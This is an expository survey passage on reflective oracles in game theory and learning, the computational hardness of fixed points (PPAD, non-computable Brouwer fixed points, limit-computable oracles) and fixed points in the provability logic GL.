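Suppose the players in the coordination game use different reflective oracles. Both would choose heads if they shared the first player's oracle, and tails if they shared the second's. Instead, the first player chooses heads, the second chooses tails, and both get nothing. Each oracle is right about machines that use it, but each player's opponent uses the other oracle.

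A shared oracle therefore coordinates the players as an agreement made before the game would. They need not have met, because their predictions all come from the same oracle, which already fixes one equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another.

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for classical game theory in which players are not special objects. This claim holds even though the agents share an oracle, because each agent can treat its opponents as ordinary parts of its environment and the theory needs no separate list of players. But the result doesn't show that rational players would reach an equilibrium on their own. Each agent uses decision theory to choose the best action given its predictions, and the oracle guarantees that everyone's predictions are correct and agree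 with one another. Classical game theory similarly assumes that all players expect the same equilibrium.

This assumption matters more in some games than in others. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so two players with different reflective oracles would still both choose heads with probability 1/2. In games with several equilibria, the choice of oracle can determine the outcome.

### Averaging over oracles

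The forum post *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* starts from the fact that the set of reflective oracles is not convex. For the machine M, averaging a reflective oracle with q = 0 and one with q = 1 can give an oracle with q = 0.7, which is not reflective. Kakutani's theorem requires each set F(x) to be convex, but the set of fixed points need not be.

As a result, the oracle's answer probabilities may have to jump when a machine changes slightly. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability c, outputs the oracle's answer about itself (at threshold 1/2) with probability 1/3, and otherwise outputs 0. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability c + q/3.

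- If c is below 1/6, this is always below 1/2, so q must be 0.
- If c is above 1/2, it is always above 1/2, so q must be 1.
- If c is between 1/6 and 1/2, q can be 0, 1 or 3/2 − 3c.

As c rises from 0 to 2/3, q has to change from 0 to 1. The third solution falls as c rises, so it can't connect these values continuously, and q has to jump somewhere. This makes it hard for an agent to reason about how changing its own policy would affect the oracle.

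For a finite set of machines that always halt, the post replaces the single oracle with a probability distribution over oracles, each of which gives definite answers. A query asks which of several options has the highest expected value, and the distribution is reflective if every answer that can occur is correct given that it occurred. In the coordination game, a coin toss can decide whether both players get the answer heads or both get tails. A player who gets heads knows that the other player did too, so heads is the best choice. The players always succeed, whereas with independent random answers they would succeed only half the time.

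These distributions correspond exactly to the correlated equilibria of a game. They form a convex set because an answer that is best under two of them, given that it occurred, is also best under any mixture of the two. The post has to rule out queries that depend on their own answer, which excludes both M and the liar machine.

The map from the parameters of the machines, such as the payoffs of a game, to the set of reflective distributions also has a closed graph. Suppose a sequence of parameters converges, and so does a sequence of reflective distributions, one for each parameter setting. Any answer with positive probability in the limit has positive probability from some point on. From then on it is at least as good as every other option, and this inequality carries over to the limit. Since the sets are non-empty and convex, the map satisfies the conditions in Kakutani's theorem. But this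 doesn't select an equilibrium. Each set contains a distribution for every Nash equilibrium, along with all mixtures of these distributions, so there is more to choose from than before.

### Cooperative oracles

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes giving each program a utility function and choosing a reflective oracle that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other reflective oracle would raise one program's utility without lowering another's.

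In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player cooperates with the probability that the other cooperates. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent, and Garrabrant wants the oracle to select 1.

Ordinary Pareto optimality can't make this selection. For every program there is another with the opposite utility function, so any change that helps one program hurts another, and every oracle counts as optimal. Garrabrant's remedy is to ignore the utility of programs that the players' own programs don't refer to, such as a third program whose utility is higher when the two players defect. With an infinite chain of players, each depending on the next, it may be impossible to satisfy this condition for every player, so a weaker version also accepts limits of optimal oracles.

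It is harder to show that some oracle makes the programs play a chosen outcome. If each player's acceptable replies to the others' strategies form a non-empty, convex set, and the map from strategies to these sets has a closed graph, Kakutani's theorem gives an outcome in which every player's strategy is an acceptable reply to the others. But the replies that a real program gives under different oracles may not form a convex set.

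Suppose player A tosses a fair coin, and player B asks the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. Since the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer yes with any probability q. If the answer is no, B makes move 3. If it is yes, B asks again and makes move 1 after a second yes or move 2 after a no. The three moves have probabilities q², q(1 − q) and 1 − q. With q = 1/2, these are 25%, 25% and 50%. With q = 1, B always makes move 1. The strategy halfway between these two has probabilities of 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. No oracle produces it, because making move 1 with probability 62.5% requires a q of about 0.79, which gives the other two moves probabilities of about 16.6% and 20.9%.

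The known result linking chosen outcomes to oracles therefore assumes that each player's strategy varies continuously with the strategies of the others. The strategies of the agents at the start of this section don't. In Matching Pennies, the first player's best reply jumps from tails to heads when the second player's probability of heads rises above 1/2.

Pareto optimality can also leave several outcomes to choose from. In the coordination game, it rules out independent random choices but not heads or tails. A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other accepts any outcome where the first cooperates. Every remaining outcome is Pareto optimal, because the second player can gain only if the first loses. Garrabrant stopped the series because a coauthor planned to turn it into a formal paper, and said years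 later that they didn't intend to return to the topic.

### Learning what the other players do

Reflective oracles have been more successful on a problem from the study of repeated games, where any reflective oracle works as long as the players share it. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start out uncertain about one another's strategies, learn by Bayes' rule, and always maximise expected utility. They proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning a positive probability for what the others actually do.

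The condition is hard to meet. Suppose the players believe their opponents use some computable strategy. The best reply to a mixture of all computable strategies may not be computable, so a player who uses it does something the others considered impossible. Allowing every strategy doesn't help, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give them all positive probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. Before reflective oracles, researchers knew only small classes with this property.

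*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses a class of hypotheses defined by machines that share a reflective oracle. A machine with the oracle can compute a mixture of all the hypotheses in the class, and the value of each action to any accuracy. This isn't enough to choose an action, because no finite accuracy can establish that two actions are exactly equal in value. The agent therefore chooses with one oracle query, as above. Its strategy is then in the class, so agents of this kind can assign positive probability to one another's strategies.

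The 2016 paper then stated briefly that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies convergence in repeated games. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its authors, point out that the paper did not prove this or explicitly construct the required class of strategies. It also wrongly claimed that the players must know their opponents are Bayesian.

Wyeth and colleagues fill the gap by constructing a strategy ζ to represent a player's beliefs about an unknown opponent. Like the universal predictor in the previous section, ζ belongs to the class and predicts nearly as well as anything else in it. The usual choice is a weighted average of all the strategies, with more weight on simpler ones. But a program may only be able to approximate these weights from below, and then it can't reliably do the division that gives the probability of the next action. The machine for ζ instead divides by its own completed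 probability for the actions so far, which it gets from the oracle.

If all players use ζ for their opponents and maximise expected utility, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold. Then, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which play stays ε-close to that of an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. This holds even in games such as Matching Pennies, whose only equilibrium is random. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, but that reply may lie outside the class, and a best reply that uses the oracle can be random when two actions are equally good.

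The players here learn what their opponents do instead of knowing it from the start, which makes this result a better basis for game theory than the result for single games. However, the players must still share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say that equilibria arise naturally only "insofar as it is natural to supply players with a common reflective oracle".

Convergence can fail if the players don't know which game they are playing. The 2016 paper gives an example where two Bayesian players repeat Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the second wins only a third of the time. The second player could do better but never deviates, because under its prior any deviation will probably lead to zero reward forever. The first player holds a similar belief about its own pattern. Thompson sampling avoids this problem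 because an agent that uses it keeps exploring. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each such player is within ε of a best reply converges to 1.

### Learning from incomplete models

The previous section's result about rules that cover only some of the bits follows from a more general theorem that Kusum proves about incomplete models. An incomplete model gives a range for the probability of the next bit instead of an exact value. For example, it might put the probability of another 1 after two 1s at 0.8 or more, and set no limits in other cases.

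The proof compares the universal predictor with a hypothesis that moves each forecast to the nearest value in the model's range. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.6 where the model requires at least 0.8, the hypothesis uses 0.8. As before, this hypothesis belongs to the predictor's class, so the predictor can do only a limited amount worse. If the model is right, each correction improves the expected score by at least twice the square of its size. The expected sum of the squared corrections is therefore at most

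(K + C) · (ln 2)/2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the model's ranges and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the sum is at most about 34.7, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,470. With probability 1, the distance between the forecasts and the range converges to zero, even if no program could generate the rest of the data.

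A range can also be a single probability, so the result covers rules such as "every third bit is a 1 with probability 0.7". Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked in 2011 whether a normalised version of ordinary Solomonoff induction can learn such rules. Kusum shows that the reflective version can, but the original question remains open.

Kusum also proves a form of calibration. When each forecast error is weighted by a computable (and therefore continuous) function of the forecast, the weighted average error converges to zero on every sequence for which the total weight grows without limit. Logical inductors generally guarantee only that the average error returns close to zero infinitely often. They may not receive a sentence's truth value for a long time, whereas Kusum's predictor receives each bit before it forecasts the next.

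### A predictor that contains its hypotheses

If a program can compute a hypothesis from the universal predictor's forecasts, that hypothesis belongs to the predictor's class. Kusum asks whether the converse can hold, so that every hypothesis in the class is computable from the forecasts.

Kusum constructs a predictor for which they are, by storing the hypotheses in forecasts that hardly affect its performance. The construction assigns a number n to each pair of a hypothesis and a history. If the hypothesis gives probability p that the next bit after that history is 1, the new predictor's forecast after a different history, n − 1 ones followed by a zero, is 1/3 + p/3. For p = 0.6, this is about 0.533, and anyone who knows the encoding can recover p by multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1.

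A sequence of bits has only one first zero, so it passes through at most one of these special histories. The new predictor therefore differs from the original in at most one forecast along any sequence. It gives every finite sequence at least a third of the original probability, so it is still a universal predictor for the class. However, recovering all the hypotheses requires its forecasts after many histories that never occur.

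Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor already has this property. Good performance alone doesn't guarantee it. For any predictor that gives every finite sequence positive probability, Kusum constructs a second predictor whose probabilities are always between half and twice those of the first, but which no program can compute from the first predictor's forecasts.

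## How hard the fixed points are to compute

A program can compute a logical inductor's prices but not a reflective oracle, although closely related fixed-point theorems prove that both exist. A logical inductor needs prices for only finitely many sentences each day, and the prices only have to be approximately right, so a program can recognise suitable ones when it finds them. A reflective oracle has to meet infinitely many conditions exactly, so a program can't confirm that it has found one by checking the conditions one at a time.

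### The cost of one day's prices

MarketMaker tries rational prices one after another until it finds suitable ones. In steps of 2⁻ᵐ, each sentence has 2ᵐ + 1 possible prices, so k sentences have (2ᵐ + 1)ᵏ combinations, each with up to 2ᵏ worlds to consider. With steps of 1/1024, two sentences have about a million combinations and four worlds. Ten sentences have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations and 1,024 worlds. Checking every combination in every world would take about 40 million years at 10¹⁸ checks a second.

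MarketMaker doesn't have to check each world separately. The trader gains most in the world where every sentence it buys is true and every sentence it sells is false, so its largest possible gain can be computed with k additions. Budgeter can't use this shortcut because it considers only plausible worlds, which have to respect the proved sentences and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Checking whether any such world exists is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

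The price steps must also get finer over time. Suppose that on day n a trader buys 2ⁿ · (1/2 − V) shares of a sentence with price V. If V is a distance d from 1/2, the trader gains about 2ⁿ · d/2 in one of the worlds. MarketMaker limits this gain to 2⁻ⁿ, so d can be at most about 2 · 2⁻²ⁿ, or about two millionths on day 10.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They expect a trade-off between the time an inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge. They also prove that no program can compute in advance how long convergence will take. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ, a day after which the price of φ stays above 2/3 if φ is a theorem. We could apply it to both φ and "not φ" and then watch the later prices until one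 was at most 2/3. This must eventually happen because the two prices add up to nearly 1 in the long run. The sentence with the low price can't be a theorem. We could therefore always rule out either a proof or a refutation of φ, but no program can do this for a theory that includes Peano arithmetic.

The limits of the prices are therefore not computable, even though each day's prices are. The limits are limit computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge to them, but there is no way to know how close the current guess is.

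### Following a path of triangles

Sperner's lemma leads to a better search than checking every triangle. We can treat each red–green edge as a door. As in the proof of the lemma, a three-coloured triangle has one door, and any other triangle has two or none. We enter the large triangle from outside through a door and leave each small triangle by its other door, if it has one. The walk can't return to a triangle, since that would take a third door, so it ends in a three-coloured triangle or leads back outside. Each walk that leads back outside uses two outer doors, and the number of outer doors is odd, so at least one walk ends in a three-coloured triangle.

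The walk can still be very long. After 20 rounds of halving there are about 1.1 trillion small triangles, and the walk may pass through a large share of them.

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD ("polynomial parity argument, directed version") in 1991 to describe problems of this type. Its defining problem uses a directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. The nodes are strings of n bits, so there can be 2ⁿ of them, too many to list, but an efficient program gives the predecessor and successor of any node. Given one node with a successor but no predecessor, the task is to find another node at the end of a path. Such a node must exist because the graph is finite, so the path that starts at the given node must also end. PPAD consists of every search problem that translates efficiently into this one. A problem is complete for PPAD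 if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, describes complete problems as among the hardest in the class.

Finding a point that a given continuous map hardly moves is PPAD-complete. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proves that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for either problem would give one for the other. Accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't help if the accuracy has to be high. The paper shows that no method runs in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, unless every PPAD problem has an efficient solution. Most researchers believe that some PPAD problems have no efficient solution. A proof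 of this would also show that P ≠ NP, because solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check.

*Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) shows that a weaker goal can be just as hard. Each player only has to do nearly as well as they would with the best strategy that spreads its probability widely, for example by giving each of n actions a probability of at most 6/n. In two-player games, finding such a pair of strategies is still PPAD-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PPAD) if the players may fall short by at most n⁻¹⁵.

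MarketMaker's task is also PPAD-hard if it must handle arbitrary traders. Let f be a map from the cube of prices to itself, built from the operations that trading strategies may use, and let a trader buy f(V) − V shares, sentence by sentence. If f raises a price by t, that price is at most 1 − t, so the trader gains at least t² if the sentence is true. If f lowers a price by t, the price is at least t, so the trader gains at least t² if the sentence is false. On day n, MarketMaker accepts only prices at which the total gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so f moves none of them by more than 2⁻ⁿᐟ², or about 0.001 on day 20. These prices are therefore an approximate fixed point of f, and finding one is PPAD-hard for maps of this kind. This doesn't show that the actual algorithm's prices are hard to find, because there MarketMaker has to handle only one particular strategy each day, TradingFirm's.

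### Calibrated forecasts of many outcomes

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, prove a similar result for forecasters. Weak calibration tests forecasts using only continuous weights, so a deterministic forecaster can achieve it. If a method can achieve weak calibration to any accuracy ε in total time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of possible outcomes, then every problem in PPAD has an efficient randomised solution.

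Their proof uses the link between leaky forecasts and Nash equilibria to build an algorithm that finds approximate equilibria. In a game where two players have d actions each, the forecaster predicts which of the d² pairs of actions will occur. Each player then draws an action from a smoothed best reply, which averages the best replies to nearby forecasts so that it varies continuously with the forecast. As before, calibration makes most forecasts approximate fixed points of the map from forecasts to replies. In a round picked at random, the replies to the forecast form an approximate equilibrium with probability above 1/2.

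For yes-or-no events, repeatedly halving an interval finds a suitable forecast quickly, so the difficulty comes from having many outcomes. The result also does not rule out methods that are efficient at a fixed accuracy but slow down sharply as ε shrinks.

### Computable maps without computable fixed points

PPAD concerns approximate fixed points, which a program can always find, however slowly, but there may be no program that computes an exact one. A number is computable if some program, given any n, can calculate it to within 2⁻ⁿ. A map is computable if some program can calculate its values to any accuracy from good enough approximations to the input.

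Every computable map f from [0, 1] to itself has a computable fixed point. If a rational number is a fixed point, it is computable. Otherwise f(x) differs from x at every rational x, so good enough approximations always show which is larger, and repeatedly halving the interval converges to a fixed point. This argument gives no way to tell which case applies to a given map, so it doesn't provide one method for all of them.

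In two dimensions, a computable map from the square to itself may have no computable fixed point. Günter Baigger constructed such a map in 1985. In 1963, V. P. Orevkov had found a computable rule that moves every computable point of the square, but it applies only to computable points and cannot be extended to a continuous map of the whole square. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter, 2008) explains both constructions. Examples are easier to find if the map need not be computable. For instance, moving every point of the square halfway towards a non-computable point leaves only that point fixed.

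Baigger's map uses a computable list of intervals that covers every computable number between 0 and 1 but leaves out some other numbers. One can cover the computable numbers by running all programs and putting an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ around the n-th program's number once the program has computed it accurately enough. The total length is at most 1/2, so the intervals can't cover every number between 0 and 1. A further step cuts the intervals into pieces that overlap only at their ends.

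Pairs of these pieces form rectangles that cover every computable point of the square. At each stage, the construction moves every point well inside the rectangles found so far towards a target, the first point on the diagonal that those rectangles don't cover. Later stages change the map only near the edge of the covered region, so a program can calculate the map's final values. Every computable point eventually lies well inside the region, so the map moves it. The targets converge to a fixed point (v, v), where v is not computable.

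When the target changes, the map gradually turns the direction of movement from the old target to the new one. This is impossible on a line, because a continuous change from moving right to moving left passes through a point that doesn't move.

*Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) calls it ironic that Brouwer, a leading advocate of constructive mathematics, is best known for a theorem without a constructive proof. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2012) reports that Brouwer had already noticed that an approximate version of the theorem is constructive.

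Maps like Baigger's never arise in a logical inductor. Each day's trading strategy is a finite formula made of sums, products, maxima and safe divisions, so its fixed points are the solutions of finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. If such a system has a solution, it has one with algebraic coordinates, like the price √(1/2) in an earlier example, and a method of Tarski's can find it. Exact prices are therefore computable, but MarketMaker uses approximate ones because it has to write prices as fractions.

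### Fixed points as paths through a tree

A tree of ever smaller squares shows how much non-computable information a fixed point can require. We divide the square into four, divide each quarter into four, and so on, calculating f more accurately each time. We delete a square once the calculation shows that f moves every point in it. Squares that contain a fixed point are never deleted, so the tree is infinite. An infinite path through the tree is a sequence of nested squares that shrink to a single point. This point is fixed, because if f moved it, we would have deleted one of those squares once the calculation was precise enough.

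Weak König's lemma is the principle that every infinite tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. The proof builds the path by always moving to a branch with infinitely many strings above it. A program can't do this, because it can't tell whether a branch that has continued so far will continue forever. Stephen Kleene constructed a computable infinite tree with no computable infinite path.

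Shioji and Tanaka (1988), in *Fixed Point Theory in Weak Second-Order Arithmetic*, show that Brouwer's theorem for the square is equivalent to weak König's lemma. They prove this in RCA₀, a weak theory that roughly guarantees only those sets that programs can compute from given ones. RCA₀ alone is enough to prove the theorem for an interval. Adding weak König's lemma is also enough to prove a version for infinite lists of numbers, so by this measure the theorem is no harder in infinitely many dimensions than in two.

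The earlier proof from Sperner's lemma used the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which is a stronger principle than Brouwer's theorem requires. Shioji and Tanaka cite Harvey Friedman's result that the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem is equivalent over RCA₀ to an axiom strictly stronger than weak König's lemma. *Computability and Analysis* gives Le Roux and Ziegler's example of a computable sequence in [0, 1] whose convergent subsequences all have limits that are not even limit-computable.

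These equivalences concern whether a fixed point exists. Brattka and colleagues show that finding one for a given map f is, in two or more dimensions, as hard as finding an infinite path through a given tree. If f always shrinks distances by at least a fixed factor, applying it repeatedly leads to the fixed point. But if f may stretch distances by up to a fixed factor above 1, however close to 1, the task is as hard as for continuous maps in general.

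### Building a reflective oracle from finite pieces

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities. If one could, we could use it to build the liar machine, which estimates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The machine outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. It tosses no coins, so its output is certain, and the oracle must answer yes or no with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to distinguish the two answers, so the machine always does the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts the requirement that the oracle be correct.

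Some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit computable, as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves by building one from finite approximations. List all queries in order. A k-partial oracle gives each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ such oracles: 3 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2 and 729 for k = 3. (The paper counts two for k = 1, overlooking one of the values 0, 1/2 and 1, but nothing depends on this.)

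To test a k-partial oracle, we run each machine in the first k queries for at most k steps. When a machine calls the oracle on a query to which the partial oracle gives the value v, the call returns 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, counting negative values as zero. With the remaining probability, the run stops without an output, as it does if the machine asks a query that isn't among the first k. These rules can only lower the probabilities of the outputs 0 and 1. If the reduced probability of a 1 is above the query's threshold p, the partial oracle must answer yes with certainty. If the reduced probability of a 0 is above 1 − p, it must answer no with certainty.

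For the liar machine with threshold 1/2, an answer probability of v makes the reduced probability of a 1 equal to 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ. If v were below 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ, this reduced probability would exceed 1/2, so v would have to be 1, which is a contradiction. The same argument for the output 0 rules out values above 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. If k = 3 gives the machine enough steps to finish, v can only be 3/8, 1/2 or 5/8. At k = 10, v must be within 1/1024 of 1/2.

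A (k + 1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if their answers to the first k queries differ by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The algorithm looks for a partial oracle that passes the test, then for an extension that also passes, and repeats this at each level, going back a level whenever it runs out of extensions. Because each level has only finitely many candidates, the algorithm eventually settles on one at each level. The answers along the resulting infinite path converge, and their limit is a reflective oracle. But nobody can tell when the algorithm has settled, since a violation many levels later may force it to go back.

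The 2016 paper calls this proof constructive, but it still depends on Kakutani's theorem, which is needed to show that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's answers gives a partial oracle that passes the test at every level, so the search can continue forever.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to machines with any finite number of outputs. For each machine and output, they require the partial oracle's answers to change from yes to no only once as the threshold rises, with at most one random answer in between. For each machine, they also require that the highest thresholds answered yes with certainty sum to at most 1 over all outputs, and that the lowest thresholds answered no with certainty sum to at least 1. In the limit, both sums equal the sum of the completed probabilities, so that sum is exactly 1. They also correct a detail of the original construction, which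 reduced the answer probabilities by only 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. With that smaller reduction, extending a partial oracle could lower a machine's output probability, which the proof does not allow.

The 2016 paper concludes that every computable game with several agents has an equilibrium consisting of limit-computable strategies. However, Wyeth and colleagues note that not all reflective oracles are limit computable, because the completions of machines that never halt can contain any information.

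### Consistent guessing and the halting problem

The consistent guessing problem, named by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, is to guess 0 or 1 for every program. If the program outputs 0 or 1, the guess has to match, but if it runs forever, either guess is fine. No program can solve this problem, because for any guesser we could write a program that runs the guesser on its own code and outputs the opposite of the guess.

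A reflective oracle can separate programs that output 1 from programs that output 0 with one query per program. We ask whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 and no if it outputs 0. If the program never halts, the oracle may answer at random, but either answer is acceptable.

Conversely, a consistent guesser is enough to construct a reflective oracle. The partial oracles that pass the test form an infinite tree, which we can encode in strings of 0s and 1s. At each fork, we run the guesser on a program that explores both branches level by level. The program outputs 1 if it first finds that branch 0 is finite, and 0 if it first finds that branch 1 is. We then follow the branch whose number the guesser outputs. If only one branch is infinite, the program halts and the guess is right. If both are infinite, we can follow either.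 The path therefore stays in the infinite part of the tree and gives a reflective oracle. The same method finds a fixed point of Baigger's map by following the tree of squares.

An oracle for the halting problem can solve consistent guessing. We ask whether the program halts, run it if it does, and guess 0 if it doesn't. But consistent guessing is strictly easier than the halting problem, by the low basis theorem. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that every computable infinite tree of 0s and 1s has a "low" infinite path. A path is low if an ordinary halting oracle can determine whether any given program halts, even when that program can consult the path.

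The construction of the path goes through all programs that can consult a path. For each one, it considers the strings in the current tree that don't yet make the program halt. A halting oracle can determine whether there are infinitely many of them, because a search for a length at which none remain will halt exactly when there are finitely many. If there are infinitely many, the construction keeps only those strings, and the program never halts on any remaining path. Otherwise the tree stays the same, and the program halts on every path through it. Some of these programs only check a single digit of the path, so the construction also determines the path itself.

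The theorem gives a low path through the tree of partial oracles, and this path defines a reflective oracle O. A program with access to the path can approximate from below, to any accuracy, the output probabilities of any machine that uses O. Suppose some such machine solved the halting problem, giving the right answer to each question with probability above 1/2. A program with the path could then solve it too, by waiting until the probability of one answer exceeded 1/2, so it could do everything that a program with a halting oracle can do. But because the path is low, a halting oracle can determine whether any program with the path halts. It could therefore determine whether any program with a halting oracle halts, which the usual contrary-program argument rules out. So no machine with O solves the halting problem. This is stronger than the earlier result that no single machine solves it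 with every reflective oracle.

### Reflective oracles with a time limit

A reflective oracle becomes computable if it only has to be right about machines with a common time limit. For a given number N, the oracle then has to answer only queries of at most N symbols about machines that always stop within N steps. There are finitely many such queries, and the machines can only ask queries of this length because they don't have time to write longer ones. As in the earlier construction of a game from a finite set of queries, consistent answers exist, and each machine's output probability is a polynomial in the answer probabilities. Tarski's method can therefore find the answers, including irrational probabilities such as 1 − √(1/2).

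The time limit has to be the same for all machines. Suppose each machine's limit could instead grow in proportion to its input n. For any program A, we could write a machine E that runs A for n steps and outputs the result if A finishes. Otherwise, E queries the oracle about its own output on input 2n and outputs the answer. Each copy of E stays within its own limit, but if A ever outputs 0 or 1, the oracle's answers pass that output back to the first copy. If A never halts, the first copy still outputs something. The oracle would therefore solve the consistent guessing problem, which no program can solve, so the oracle would be uncomputable.

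Even with a common limit, the answers can take far longer than N steps to compute. Let A be a program that uses 100 bits of memory and eventually outputs 0 or 1, perhaps after nearly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. For each possible memory state of A, define a machine that carries out one step of A from that state. If this step finishes the computation, the machine outputs the result. Otherwise it asks the oracle about the machine for the next state and outputs the answer. Each machine needs only enough time to carry out one step and write down one query. The last machine outputs A's result, so the oracle must give that result when asked about it. The machine before it therefore outputs the same result, and so on back to the first machine. A single query about the first machine thus gives A's result.

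## How fixed points work in provability logic

The fixed points of provability logic are simple enough to work out on paper, whereas no program can compute a reflective oracle, and finding a single day's prices for a logical inductor can take an astronomically long search. A short procedure gives a formula for each fixed point, and any two solutions to the same equation are provably equivalent. However, the equations are more restricted, because a sentence may refer to its own provability but not directly to its own truth.

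### The logic GL

The standard system of provability logic is GL, named after Gödel and Martin Löb. Its formulas consist of letters such as p and q, the usual connectives, ⊤ for a tautology, ⊥ for a contradiction, and the box, □. The formula □A means that a chosen theory, here Peano arithmetic (PA), proves A. For example, □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent.

The axioms of GL are all tautologies and all formulas of the forms

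- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A.

The rules let us infer B from A and A → B, and □A from any A that GL proves. GL also proves □A → □□A, which means that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The axiom □(□A → A) → □A expresses Löb's theorem in modal form. The theorem states that PA proves □A → A ("if A is provable, then A") only when it proves A, even though □A → A is true for every A because all theorems of PA are true. Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 whether sentences equivalent to their own provability are provable. Löb's theorem implies that they all are.

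The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from the diagonal lemma. Suppose PA proves □A → A. The lemma gives a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → A).

1. Since PA proves B → (□B → A), it also proves □B → (□□B → □A).
2. PA proves □B → □□B, so it proves □B → □A.
3. By assumption PA proves □A → A, so it proves □B → A.
4. B is equivalent to □B → A, so PA proves B.
5. PA therefore proves □B as well, and by step 3 it proves A.

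Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥. If PA proved □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses PA's own consistency, it would prove ⊥.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that these axioms are complete for PA. GL proves a modal formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic and the box with PA's formula for provability.

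### Models in which every chain of worlds ends

A model of GL is a finite tree of worlds. Each world assigns true or false to every sentence letter, and □A is true at a world if A is true at all later worlds on the branches that start there. Because the tree is finite and no world is later than itself, every chain of worlds ends. An end world has no later worlds, so every formula □A is true there, even □⊥.

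Löb's axiom holds because every chain of worlds ends. Suppose □A is false at some world w. Then A is false at some world after w, and we can choose a last such world v. A is true everywhere after v, so □A is true at v. Since A is false at v, □A → A is false there too, and so □(□A → A) is false at w. In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved the converse, that any formula true at every world of every such tree is provable in GL.

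The rank of a world is the number of steps in the longest chain that starts from it, so end worlds have rank 0. The worlds after a world of rank 3 have ranks 0, 1 and 2. The truth value of a formula without letters therefore depends only on the rank, and it stops changing once the rank reaches the maximum number of nested boxes in the formula. If PA proves only truths, this final value is the formula's truth value when □ is read as "PA proves". For example, □⊥ is true at rank 0 and false from rank 1 on, and the final value is correct because PA does not prove ⊥.

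### The fixed-point theorem

A formula A(p) is modalized in p if every p in it lies inside a box. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized, but ¬p and p ∧ □p are not. De Jongh and Sambin's theorem states that if A(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula B that does not contain p, has no letters that A(p) lacks, and satisfies

GL proves B ↔ A(B).

Any other formula with this property is provably equivalent to B, and an algorithm finds B from A(p).

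We can solve simple equations by starting at rank 0 and working upwards. Take p ↔ ¬□p, the equation for Gödel's sentence.

- At rank 0, □p is true, so p is false.
- At rank 1, p is false at the later worlds, so □p is false and p is true.
- At every higher rank, there is still a later world of rank 0 where p is false, so □p is false and p is true.

The solution is false at the end worlds and true everywhere else, just like ¬□⊥. A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA. The same method gives the other results in this table.

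| Informal reading | Equation | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am not provable" | p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ (PA is consistent) |
| "I am provable" | p ↔ □p | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| "My negation is provable" | p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) |
| "I am undecidable" | p ↔ (¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p) | false | false | false | ⊥ |

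The sentence in the last row is equivalent to its own undecidability, which makes it refutable and therefore false. This may be surprising, because Gödel's sentence is undecidable.

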